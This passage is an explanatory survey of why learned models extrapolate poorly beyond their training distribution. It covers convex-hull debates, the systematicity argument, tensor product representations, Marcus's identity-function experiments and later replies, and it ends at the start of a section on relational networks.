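# Extrapolation beyond the training distribution: why learned models struggle, and what relational and structured models offer

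## What interpolation and extrapolation mean for a learned model

In machine learning, extrapolation is prediction on inputs of a kind that could not have occurred among a model's training examples. A network that learned addition from numbers below 100 extrapolates when it adds two numbers in the thousands, and a translation system trained on sentences of up to ten words extrapolates when it translates a sentence of thirty. Interpolation is prediction on inputs of the same kind as the training examples. Learned models usually interpolate well and often extrapolate badly, and researchers have disagreed since the late 1980s about why this happens and how to fix it. Some build networks around objects and the relations between them, so that what a network learns about some items can carry over to others. Others argue that ordinary networks achieve the same result with suitable data, better training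 or greater scale.

### Learning from examples

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with examples that each pair an input with the right output, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, or two numbers with their sum. An algorithm, nearly always a version of gradient descent, then changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the average error on the examples.

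Learning theory treats training examples as random draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce. If a program makes training inputs by picking whole numbers from 1 to 100 at random, the support is those hundred numbers, and 101 lies outside it. Engineers normally test a model on fresh examples from the same distribution. A good score shows that the model has done more than memorise its training examples, but it doesn't show how the model will perform on inputs outside the support, because neither the training set nor the test set can contain any.

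Four types of network recur in research on extrapolation. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, passes a list of numbers through successive layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, max(0, x). A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and updates an internal state with the same learned function at every step. A graph network represents objects as nodes and relations as edges, and applies the same learned function to every node or edge. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version in which a small MLP takes in the features of a node, one neighbour and the edge between them; the network sums the results over all neighbours and repeats the process several times. A transformer, the type behind large language models, updates each element of a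 sequence with information from the others, weighted by a learned measure of similarity called attention.

An MLP has a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot accept a longer list. The other three reuse one function at every position, node or step, so they can accept inputs of varying size, but their answers on larger inputs may still be wrong.

### Many functions fit the same data

Suppose the training inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the right output always equals the input. The function f(x) = x fits every example, and so does a function that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. The two are identical between 0 and 1, so no number of training examples can distinguish them, but at x = 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 1. Any other continuation beyond 1 would fit the examples just as well.

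Extrapolation is a different problem from a shortage of data. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that learning can fail outside the support even when the support is infinite, because a learner with infinitely many possible training points may still never see the inputs on which two candidate functions differ. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that standard training, which minimises average error on the examples, recovers the average output for each input within the support, but there is no prior reason for the result to hold elsewhere.

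Something other than the data must therefore pick one function from the many that fit. This is called inductive bias. It includes anything that makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data, such as the structure of the network, the training algorithm or the way the inputs are coded. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) imagines scientists who measure the height of a surface along a single straight line and find that it follows cos(√(x² + 400)). To predict the surface away from the line, they could repeat the same curve at every value of the second coordinate, y, which gives parallel ridges. Or they could notice that 400 is 20² and replace it with y², which gives cos(√(x² + y²)), a circular ripple. The measured curve is then an off-centre slice through the ripple. Both surfaces match every measurement. Ord conjectures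 that the ripple is the uniquely best answer, or very nearly so, because it has no arbitrary constant. That preference for simplicity is an inductive bias, and a learner without it has no grounds for choosing the ripple.

Network structure alone rules out very little, since a large enough MLP can approximate practically any continuous function on a bounded region. Xu and colleagues point out that an MLP's behaviour outside the training data is still not arbitrary, because gradient descent favours some of the fitting functions over others. With ReLU units, the favoured functions soon become nearly linear beyond the data, which helps if the true function is x but hurts if it is x². Any bias can fail in this way, because whatever a learner predicts at a point outside the support, some function that fits the training data makes the prediction wrong. People face the same gap in their evidence,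 so this underdetermination does not show that neural networks are worse at extrapolation than people. The comparison depends on how well each learner's bias suits the tasks at hand.

### Extrapolation error

Xu and colleagues give a formal definition that makes the idea measurable. Let X be the full domain of interest and D the support of the training distribution, a smaller set within X. Let g be the true function and f the model that training produces. Choose a probability distribution P over the inputs in X that lie outside D, and a loss function ℓ that measures how far a prediction is from the truth. Then

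extrapolation error = E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], for x distributed according to P.

Extrapolation error is the average loss on inputs from outside the support. The flat-line function above has zero error on the support, from 0 to 1. With squared difference as the loss, its loss at a point x beyond 1 is (x − 1)². If P spreads test inputs evenly between 1 and 2, the average loss is 1/3. If P spreads them evenly between 1 and 11, the average is 33.3, a hundred times as large, although the model and the task are the same. An extrapolation error therefore means little without a description of P.

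### Five kinds of novelty

An input can fall outside the support in several ways, and success with one is weak evidence about the others.

| Kind of novelty | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Values beyond the range | Sums of numbers up to 100 | Sums of numbers in the thousands |
| New combinations | Red circles, blue squares | Red squares |
| Greater length or size | Sentences of up to ten words | Sentences of thirty words |
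| New items | Patterns made from one set of symbols | The same patterns made from symbols absent in training |
| New rules | Puzzles that turn on rotation or recolouring | Puzzles that turn on a rule no training puzzle used |

New combinations are the most exactly defined case. Ten shapes and 10 colours make 100 pairs. An experimenter withholds 20 pairs, two for each shape and two for each colour, and trains a model on the other 80. Each shape still occurs in training with eight colours, and each colour with eight shapes, so only the 20 withheld pairings are new. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) calls this "out-of-combination" and classes it as a special case of prediction outside the support. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025), the condition is that every element has a positive probability in training but some combinations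 have zero probability.

The choice of pairs to withhold matters as much as their number. Withholding all ten colours of two shapes also removes 20 pairs, but those two shapes then never occur in training, so the model is tested on new items. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) likewise counts a problem as compositional only if every component of the test inputs occurred in training.

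The examples leave the grid underdetermined too. If the task is to answer yes or no for each pair, there are 2²⁰ ways to fill in the 20 missing answers, a little over a million, and all of them agree with the 80 examples. A learner that assumes shape and colour contribute separately to the answer has far fewer options. Since 2023, researchers have studied as a separate question how many combinations it needs to narrow those options to one.

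New rules are the hardest case to fit into the formal definition, because it assumes one true function g, and a new rule is a new g. The usual solution is to treat demonstrations as part of the input. A puzzle then consists of a few solved cases and an unsolved one, and g maps the whole puzzle to the answer. Training on many such puzzles can teach a model to work out rules. Ord describes this as the difference between learning a generalisation and learning to generalise, and gives the example of systems that turn a still photograph into a short film. These systems are trained on films, so they practise predicting later frames from an earlier one, which would be extrapolation for a system trained only on photographs.

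### The dispute over the convex hull

Under an older, geometric definition, a prediction is interpolation if the new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points and extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points consists of every weighted average of them, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one. For points on a line, it is the stretch from the smallest to the largest, and for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band around them.

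*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, January 2021) applied the definition to two standard image datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Every test image in both datasets lay outside the hull of the training images. For CIFAR-10, this was still true when the images were represented by the 64 features that a trained network computes just before its final decision. The distances to the hull were moderate, at most about a quarter of its diameter.

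Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that in any realistic data set of more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training data. A blog post of the same title uses simulations to show how quickly the number of samples needed to avoid this rises with dimension. With normally distributed points in two dimensions, about ten samples give a new point an even chance of landing inside the hull, while in seven dimensions more than 250 are needed. This happens because high-dimensional volume lies mostly near the surface. In a ball of 100 dimensions, over 99% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius, so a new point is nearly always close to the edge, where a flat cut can separate it from all the others.

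Balestriero and colleagues use a theorem about N points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of those N points tends to one as d grows if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion examples.

That figure is far too low because the statement misreports the 1988 result, which concerns whether any of the N points lies inside the hull of the others. At around 2^(d/2) points, it becomes likely that at least one does, which is a much weaker condition than near-certainty for each new point. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, give the thresholds for a new point. The threshold is roughly d^(d/2) for a ball, or 10¹⁰⁰ at d = 100, and about 2.14^d for a cube, or 10³³. These are limits for large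 d and only rough guides at 100, but the correction strengthens the argument of Balestriero and colleagues. The requirement is no easier to meet for normally distributed data. Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024), in *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples*, derive a sample size that suffices, and it grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power d.

New images can fall outside the hull of the training data even if real images vary in only a few underlying ways, such as pose or lighting, and so occupy a thin curved sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues found that even for points along a one-dimensional curve, the number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the hull grows exponentially with d if the curve bends through all d dimensions. This is because the number depends on the dimension of the smallest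 flat space that contains the data. They also tested the features that ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, computes from each picture. With 10 features chosen at random from the 512, between 90% and 95% of test images in three collections lay inside the hull, but with 30 features, only between 0% and 14% did. They concluded that successful networks extrapolate all the time and that hull membership does not indicate how well a model will perform.

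Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometric argument but rejected the choice of space. Suppose two units each respond most strongly at one position along a line, with a response that fades on either side. Any position between two training positions is inside their hull on the line. When the two responses are plotted against each other, however, the intermediate positions trace an arc that bows away from the straight segment between its ends, so all of them fall outside the hull. To find the equivalent of that line in trained networks, Bonnasse-Gahot added an autoencoder to networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The autoencoder is a second network that compresses the 128 activities of the last hidden layer into a much narrower layer and then reconstructs them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve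 the original accuracy, and in that smaller space nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

The two sets of measurements hardly conflict. Both show most test points inside the hull when there are few dimensions and most of them outside when there are many. The disagreement is about which space matters. One objection to using the autoencoder's space is that reducing the number of dimensions can make extrapolation look like interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues had already illustrated this by applying eight popular dimension-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the rest, but the resulting two-dimensional plots did not preserve this property and made the corners look like cases of interpolation.

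Bonnasse-Gahot also compared hull membership with distance to the nearest training example as predictors of error. The narrow layer had 16 numbers, and about half the test images fell inside the hull. Distance predicted errors better. Models tended to misclassify images far from any training example, even inside the hull, and to correctly classify images just outside the hull but close to an example. The pattern was less clear for MLPs on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly. Both sides therefore came to doubt that the hull is the boundary that matters.

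The support is a better boundary than the hull, so from here on interpolation means prediction inside the support and extrapolation means prediction outside it, except where the hull is named. One reason is that the hull depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the shapes and colours in the grid are numbered from 1 to 10, a withheld pair from the middle of the grid lies inside the hull of the others. If each shape and each colour has its own yes-or-no input, as is common with neural networks, the same pair lies outside the hull. It is outside the support under both encodings. The hull also contains many points that could never occur as data, such as an even blend of a frog image and a lorry image. In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the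 training hull, and a network's accuracy fell from over 90% to 33%. The move turned the task from extrapolation into interpolation by the geometrical definition, but many of the altered images were vague and ambiguous even to a person. They had probably left the support of the training distribution, so the drop is what one would expect under the support definition.

Defining extrapolation by the support also has drawbacks. The definition ignores distance, so a model trained on numbers from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 is extrapolating at both 5 and 5,000, although 5 is usually much easier. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* reserves the word "interpolation" for gaps like the one between 4 and 6. The support of a normal distribution is the whole space, so no point counts as extrapolation, however improbable it is. And nobody can write down the support of all photographs or of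 all the text on the internet. Experimenters mostly avoid these problems by deciding in advance which values, pairs, lengths or symbols to leave out of the training data, then testing on those.

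## 1988 to 2001: the argument that neural networks cannot extend a rule to new items

A dispute about the human mind strongly influenced the practice of testing models on deliberately withheld material. In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists, known as connectionists, began to model language and reasoning with small neural networks. Their opponents, the classicists, held that thinking is more like running a computer program, in which rules operate on symbols. In 1988 classicists argued that nothing in the design of a neural network ensures that it will handle new combinations of familiar elements. In 1998 they argued that the usual networks cannot learn a rule from some items and apply it to others.

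### The systematicity argument

The best-known attack came from the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They begin by observing that mental abilities come in clusters. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, but no native speaker does. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and argue that thought has it as well as language. They also extend it to animals, betting that no animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle yet be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

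Their next premise is that systematicity is no accident. A theory of the mind therefore has to explain why minds with arbitrary gaps do not occur, rather than just stipulate that they don't.

Classical theory explains this by proposing that mental representations have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged. The thoughts about John and the girl use the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can form one can form the other. Inference works similarly. A machine that writes P whenever it is given an expression of the form "P and Q" will do so for any P and Q, including expressions it has never processed before.

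The last premise is that connectionist theory has no such explanation. In a simple network, one unit stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and a connection lets the first excite the second. The unit for "A and B" has no internal parts that correspond to the parts of its label. A designer could therefore connect "P, Q and R" to "P" without connecting "P and Q" to "P", and the network would draw only the first inference. Spreading each representation over many units does not solve the problem, because the pieces of an activity pattern need not stand for anything.

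Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that connectionists face a dilemma. If their networks lack structured representations, connectionists cannot explain systematicity. If the networks have structured representations and processes that respond to that structure, connectionism only describes how the brain's hardware runs a classical program. It would then not compete with classical psychology, just as a theory of transistors does not compete with a description of software.

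A mind with a small, finite repertoire could still be systematic, so the argument does not depend on the idea that people can understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists had already rejected that idea, pointing out that people get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about explanation, so performance alone cannot settle it. They accept that someone could build a network that has a unit for "b loves a" whenever it has one for "a loves b", but they ask for a mechanism that guarantees this in every such network. A network that passes a test of compositional generalisation shows that success is possible but does not explain why it had to happen. Classical theory has a similar weakness, because a programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". Structured symbols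 produce systematic behaviour only if the rules that operate on them are general.

### Does it matter how the program runs?

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted the second half of the dilemma, that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They also pointed out that connectionists had been trying to build structured representations in networks since at least 1981, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

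Chater and Oaksford's case for the relevance of hardware rests partly on speed. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so a mental process that lasts less than a second has time for only about 100 steps in sequence. Suppose a program adds two numbers by repeatedly taking one from the second and adding one to the first. This symbolic procedure is correct, but it needs a million steps to add a million to a million, which most people can do in under a second. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued that the limit rules out only the absurd idea that brains run programs the way electronic computers do, and that firing may not be the relevant event in the brain. Chater and Oaksford answered that even a limit 10 or 100 times higher would exclude many procedures.

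Chater and Oaksford made a similar point about damage. If words with similar meanings have similar activity patterns, partial damage to one pattern may turn it into the pattern for a related word. Copying an arbitrary code to several places protects the memory but does not produce that sort of error. They also complained that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked the most persuasive attraction of networks, their ability to learn.

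These points give psychologists a reason to study implementation, but they do not explain systematicity. A connectionist who wanted to explain it still had to show how a network could represent a structure.

### Tensor product representations

A network that activates its units for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" together does not record who is chasing whom, because "dogs chase cats" activates the same units. A separate unit for each pairing of word and role, such as cats-as-agent, distinguishes the two sentences. But Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that cats-as-agent then has no more connection with cats-as-patient than with any other unit. The network needs variable binding, a way to attach a particular item to an abstract role so that a rule stated over roles applies to any item.

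In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a general method, the tensor product representation. Every item, or filler, has a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, and so does every role. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network takes their outer product, written f ⊗ r: it multiplies each number in f by each number in r and arranges the results in a grid. The representation of a whole structure is the sum of the grids for all its bindings:

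S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃.

For "cats chase dogs", let the fillers be cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1) and chase = (1, 1). Let the roles be agent = (1, 2, 2), verb = (2, 1, −2) and patient = (2, −2, 1). Each binding is then a grid of two rows and three columns.

| Binding | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ agent | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| chase ⊗ verb | 2, 1, −2 | 2, 1, −2 |
| dogs ⊗ patient | 0, 0, 0 | 2, −2, 1 |
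| Sum | 3, 3, 0 | 4, −1, −1 |

Six units represent the whole sentence, with activities equal to the six numbers in the bottom row of the table. To find out who is doing the chasing, we multiply each row of the sum by the agent vector, number by number, and add up the results. The first row gives 3×1 + 3×2 + 0×2 = 9, and the second gives 4×1 − 1×2 − 1×2 = 0. Dividing by 9, the squared length of the agent vector, yields (1, 0), which is "cats". This step, called unbinding, works because the three role vectors are at right angles to one another, so the terms for the verb and the patient become zero. The same procedure with the patient vector gives (0, 1), or "dogs". "Dogs chase cats" has the same fillers and roles but a different sum, with 4, −1, −1 in the first row and 3, 3, 0 in the second.

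In the tensor product scheme, a new word needs only a new vector, not new units. The scheme also needs fewer units overall, as the psychologist Gary Marcus showed with an example in *Relations between Variables* (2001). With 128 possible items and four roles, a network with one unit for every pairing needs 512 units. If each item has a seven-number code and each role a two-number code, the tensor product scheme needs 7 + 2 + 14 = 23, which is enough for one binding at a time. With two numbers per role, only two roles can be at right angles to each other, so a network that has to hold all four bindings at once and recover each exactly needs four numbers per role. That requires 7 + 4 + 28 = 39 units, still far fewer than 512.

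Earlier the same year, in a reply to previous versions of Smolensky's proposal, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin had objected that the parts of a tensor product are not actually present in the network. A written sentence about cats physically contains the word "cats", but the network contains only the sum, and the grid for "cats ⊗ agent" appears nowhere in it. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that an absent part cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain behaviour as a classical symbol can. They added that the architecture does not guarantee that a network able to represent one sentence can also represent its reverse.

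The point about causes is the weaker of the two. Unbinding is a weighted sum, which a network layer computes, so a later layer with the right weights will respond to the agent whatever the rest of the sentence contains. The point about necessity is harder to answer. "Cats" has the same vector as agent and as patient only because the designer chose it, and a different designer could have used two unrelated vectors. Experiments are needed to show whether training leads networks to this sort of structure, and researchers have since looked for it inside trained models and built binding directly into new ones.

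### The identity function

Marcus moved the dispute from what networks can represent to what they can learn. In one puzzle, the inputs 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 are each paired with an identical output, and the task is to give the output for 1111. Nearly everyone Marcus asked said 1111, having concluded that the output copies the input. This rule is the identity function, f(x) = x. But the final digit is 0 in every example, so the examples fit 1110 equally well, and a typical network gives that answer.

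The original experiments, in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), used MLPs with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs. A network trained on all 1,024 strings of ten binary digits learned to copy them. A network trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, copied the other digits of an odd number but changed the final 1 to a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, the number of hidden units or the number of layers made no difference.

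A second experiment used a simple recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. It had one input unit and one output unit for each of 13 words. Marcus trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People complete this with "blicket", but the network either predicted a familiar word such as "rose" or made no strong prediction.

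Marcus's impossibility claim covers only feature values absent from training, which correspond to new items. He defined a network's training space as all inputs made up entirely of feature values that occurred in training. If the features are colour and shape, a red square is inside the training space of a network that has seen red circles and blue squares. Marcus described generalisation to such inputs as interpolation, although a red square lies outside the support of the training distribution if training could never have produced one.

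In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton trained a well-known network on 100 of 104 facts about two families, such as who was whose mother. It answered three of the four withheld questions correctly in one run and all four in another, but every person in those questions had already appeared in training. Each new person would need a new unit, so telling the network that Cain's sibling is Abel would not enable it to work out that Abel's sibling is Cain.

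### Why the last digit stays off

The failure follows from the rule by which these networks learn. Consider the four-digit version, with a layer of hidden units between the inputs and the outputs. Let hₐ be the activity of hidden unit a, oⱼ the activity of output unit j, and tⱼ the correct digit. The output units use a smooth function that keeps their activity between 0 and 1. After each example, backpropagation, the standard way to carry out gradient descent in a network, changes the weight from hidden unit a to output unit j by

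η × (tⱼ − oⱼ) × oⱼ × (1 − oⱼ) × hₐ,

where η is a small constant called the learning rate. Apart from the learning rate and the activity of the hidden unit, the formula contains only the target and activity of output j itself. Nothing in it depends on whether the other outputs were right.

When every training number is even, t₄ is always 0, and the change for the fourth output becomes

−η × o₄² × (1 − o₄) × hₐ.

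This change is never positive. For example, if o₄ is 0.5, hₐ is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.01. Successive examples lower the weights until the fourth output stays off for any input. The first output is trained on targets of both 0 and 1 and learns to match the first input, but this learning does not change the fourth output's weights.

The input side has a similar problem. Training changes each weight from an input unit to a hidden unit by a multiple of the input's activity. The fourth input is always 0 during training, so its outgoing weights keep their random starting values. When the network is given 1111, the fourth input sends an arbitrary signal through these untrained weights, and the network outputs 1110 because the fourth output has learned to stay off.

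The outputs do influence one another indirectly, because errors from all of them help to shape the hidden units. *Relations between Variables* accepts this but argues that it cannot solve the problem. However useful the hidden units become, the fourth output still has to learn its own weights from them, and its target is off in every training example.

More training does not necessarily help. Marcus trained one network to invert all 16 four-digit binary strings, swapping 1s and 0s, with an extra input that indicated whether to invert or copy. He then trained it to copy, but only with strings that ended in 0. The fourth input and output had both been on and off many times during the inversion training, but the network still failed to copy 1111. By the same reasoning, a network trained on "an X is an X" with 999 words will not learn to complete the sentence for a thousandth word.

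The derivation depends on each digit having its own weights. If a single weight w instead connects every input digit xⱼ to the matching output digit oⱼ, then oⱼ = w × xⱼ. Training on the first three digits sets w = 1, and the network then copies the fourth digit correctly without separate training on it. Marcus considered a similar network, in which a window moves along the string and passes each digit through the same connection. He agreed that it could copy anything, but classed it as an implementation of the symbolic procedure "for each digit in the string, copy the digit". He said the same of a network that represents a whole number as the activity of a single unit and passes it on with a weight of 1.

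Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a symbolic operation. For Marcus, a network that applies one function to every item has variables, whether or not its designer calls them that. An engineer can describe the same network as having a suitable inductive bias. Both would agree that the network has to share weights across the items the rule covers. The recurrent network in the "blicket" experiment shared weights across word positions, but the rule applied across words, and the network had separate weights for each word.

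### Seven-month-old infants

Marcus's evidence about people's answers to the digit puzzle was informal, and adults bring years of education to it. In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues published firmer evidence, from an experiment with infants, that people extend patterns to new items. For two minutes, seven-month-olds listened to three-syllable "sentences" in an artificial language. Some heard an ABA pattern, as in "ga ti ga" and "li ti li", and others heard an ABB pattern, as in "ga ti ti". The infants then heard test sentences made entirely from new syllables. Half had the familiar pattern and half had the other, so an infant trained on ABA might hear "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed beside the loudspeaker playing the sentence, and the experimenters measured how long the infant looked towards the light.

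Each of the three experiments tested 16 infants. In the first, infants looked for an average of about nine seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and about six when it was familiar, and 15 of the 16 looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern. The second experiment controlled for the sounds of the syllables. Training used only voiced consonants, like "d" and "b", while the test sentences mixed voiced and unvoiced ones, so infants could not have learned from training how the two kinds should follow each other. Again, 15 of 16 looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern. The third compared AAB with ABB. Both patterns contain a doubled syllable, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing a repetition, and all 16 looked longer for the unfamiliar one.

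Marcus tried the same task on a simple recurrent network. It failed to predict the last syllable of the new sentences, whether its units represented whole syllables or phonetic features such as voicing. Within a year, other researchers had proposed at least nine network models of the infants' behaviour. *Relations between Variables* concludes that, of these, only the models that apply one operation to every syllable capture the results.

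Some cases support that conclusion better than others. In a model by Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman, an outside supervisor produced the training signal by applying a rule: 1 if two syllables were the same and 0 otherwise. The model does not explain where that rule came from. Thomas Shultz's model used one unit for each position in the sentence and represented each syllable as a number, so a single connection could copy any syllable. That counts as a rule if one accepts the broad definition Marcus favoured.

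Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes proposed a model without any obvious rule. They added a second hidden layer to a recurrent network and froze some of its weights after training. The network then learned new sentences faster if they followed the old pattern. Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao found a case in which this model and infants differ. After training on one pattern and exposure to "wo fe wo", the model favoured "fe wo wo" over "fe wo fe", apparently because it had learned which syllable tends to come last. The model therefore predicts that infants would look longer at "fe wo fe", the sequence it favoured less. Infants instead looked longer at "fe wo wo", as expected if they had learned the ABA pattern.

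### Are the new items really new?

Elman, whose recurrent network Marcus had criticised, thought the failure was unremarkable. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), he compared a network with an unused input unit to a cat reared without ever seeing horizontal stripes. The cat's brain fails to develop cells that respond to such stripes, and nobody expects the cat to generalise to them. An infant who hears a new syllable in a laboratory has already heard its component sounds thousands of times at home, whereas a network has usually had no experience outside the experiment.

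Elman thought it mattered more whether a network could use a familiar word in a new grammatical position. He trained one on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was sometimes the subject but never the object, then tested whether it would predict "boy" after "the girl talks to". After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, it predicted "boy" only weakly. After 10,000, it treated "boy" as an acceptable continuation. The network had learned from other sentences that "boy" behaves like "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", which did occur as objects. After much more training on sentences in which "boy" was never an object, the network stopped generalising in this way.

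Marcus had found a similar rise and fall. After training on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan, a network given "John blickets" predicted Mary and Susan about equally. With further training on "John blickets Susan", it predicted Mary less and less strongly. Elman considered such a decline reasonable when a gap in the data persists even though data are plentiful. Marcus objected that hearing "John blickets Susan" should not make a person less willing to accept "John blickets Mary".

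The two simulations are consistent with each other and with the weight-update rule. A network can learn that a word belongs to a familiar class and predict any member of that class. Copying is different because each new input has its own new output, which the network cannot identify from the class alone. Elman's result is therefore evidence about new combinations, but it does not solve the "blicket" problem.

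Other connectionists disputed that the infants' behaviour showed they had learned rules. They agreed that a network generalises only if new inputs activate some of the same units as old ones, but pointed out that this overlap can arise in the hidden layers, after learning, even if the raw inputs share nothing. Infants might also encode sounds relative to their neighbours. If the syllables varied in loudness, for example, "loud, soft, soft" could occur in both training and test. Or infants might perceive directly whether a syllable repeats an earlier one. AAB would then end in "same, different" and ABB in "different, same", and a learner could pick up either sequence by counting.

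Better-controlled recordings could test the loudness explanation. The idea of a built-in repetition detector is harder to separate from Marcus's view, because a detector that responds to any repeated syllable, including one it has never encountered, already does the part of the task that the MLP could not learn. Marcus would call this an operation over variables, while his critics would call it a feature of perception and attribute the rest of the task to statistical learning. The experiment shows that infants can generalise the pattern, but both descriptions are consistent with that result.

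Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, agreed with part of each side. "Blicket" is a new word, but its letters and sounds are familiar, so people who complete "a blicket is a" may not be going outside their training space. To show that they are, Marcus would need evidence that the brain represents each word separately from its sounds. Hadley still thought that the usual networks failed to capture how quickly people pick up new patterns. People who read "rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and "frog biffle biffle zarple zarple frog" know at once how to continue a sentence that starts with "blicket biffle biffle". They cannot have practised the pattern, because it does not exist in English. Hadley argued that connections between neurons change too slowly for people to learn it by training in a few seconds, so they must be combining skills they already have. Hadley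 proposed a different challenge for connectionists, which was to build a network that can pick up a pattern immediately as a side effect of its earlier training, without classical symbols.

### Random and pretrained vectors

Two decades later, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, traced the failure to the way the early experiments encoded their inputs. Those experiments used what they call featural representations, in which each input unit stands for one interpretable property, such as "red", or one whole item, such as "rose". They argue mathematically that networks with such inputs cannot extend equality to new features, and so agree with Marcus about the networks he tested. But most modern networks represent an item as a list of numbers that have no individual meaning. The numbers may be random or come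 from earlier training on another task.

Suppose a network has to judge whether two items are the same, and one of its hidden units has a list of weights u for the first item and another list v for the second. If both items have the vector x, the unit receives u·x + v·x, or (u + v)·x, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. If training makes v equal to −u, this total is zero for every pair of identical items, including items the network has never seen. For two different items x and y, the total is u·(x − y), which is usually not zero. Several such units together can therefore distinguish "same" from "different".

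When each item has its own input unit, training can make v the opposite of u only for the items it includes. A new item uses two weights that still have their random starting values, which almost never cancel. When each item is a random vector, it activates nearly every input unit, so training on enough different items adjusts all the weights, including those a new item uses. But if there are fewer training items than numbers in each vector, the weights can cancel for every training item without being exact opposites, and they may not cancel for a new one.

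Geiger and colleagues tested networks on three tasks, each time using a completely separate set of items for the final test. In the simplest, a network judged whether two items were the same. In the second, based on the infant study, a recurrent network was given a new item and had to produce a different item and then the first one again, making an ABA sequence. It learned this from correct examples alone, although the researchers had to modify the usual design, which can predict only words from a fixed list. The third task was to judge whether two pairs matched. AA matches BB because the items within each pair are identical, but AA does not match BC. Premack and other researchers had found that only apes with language training or other special training succeeded at this. A network that had learned only the simplest task could solve the third without further training.

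These networks learned equality without a built-in operation for comparing or copying symbols, which refutes the claim that networks need one to do so. The derivation from the weight-update rule still holds for inputs and outputs with one unit per feature. Marcus had anticipated this sort of answer in 1998. He argued that if a network succeeds only because someone chose the right input vectors, the success is explained by that choice and not by the network. The objection has some force here, since Geiger and colleagues gave every item its own vector and assumed that the network could retrieve it reliably each time, whereas a child has to learn to recognise "ga" as the same syllable in different voices before comparing it with anything. But random vectors contain no information about which items are equal or what equality is, so the networks still had to learn the relation.

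Geiger and colleagues also point out a difficulty for the symbolic account. Bees and newborn babies can detect identity relations. If success on such a task proves that an animal has symbols, then bees have them, and the theory does not explain why apes and preschool children struggle with some versions of the task. Animals often need hundreds or thousands of trials, and they do better after training on more varied examples. This gradual improvement resembles learning in a network. But the seven-month-olds picked up a pattern in two minutes, and a network that learns equality slowly from many examples does not explain how they did it.

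## 2016 to 2018: networks built from objects and relations

Marcus had argued that a network can extend a rule to new items only if it applies the same operation to all of them. From 2016, researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind built networks on a related idea, applying one learned function to every pair of objects in a scene. Whatever the network learns from one pair therefore carries over to all the others. The functions are ordinary MLPs trained by gradient descent, and the designer fixes only how they are connected.

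### Interaction networks

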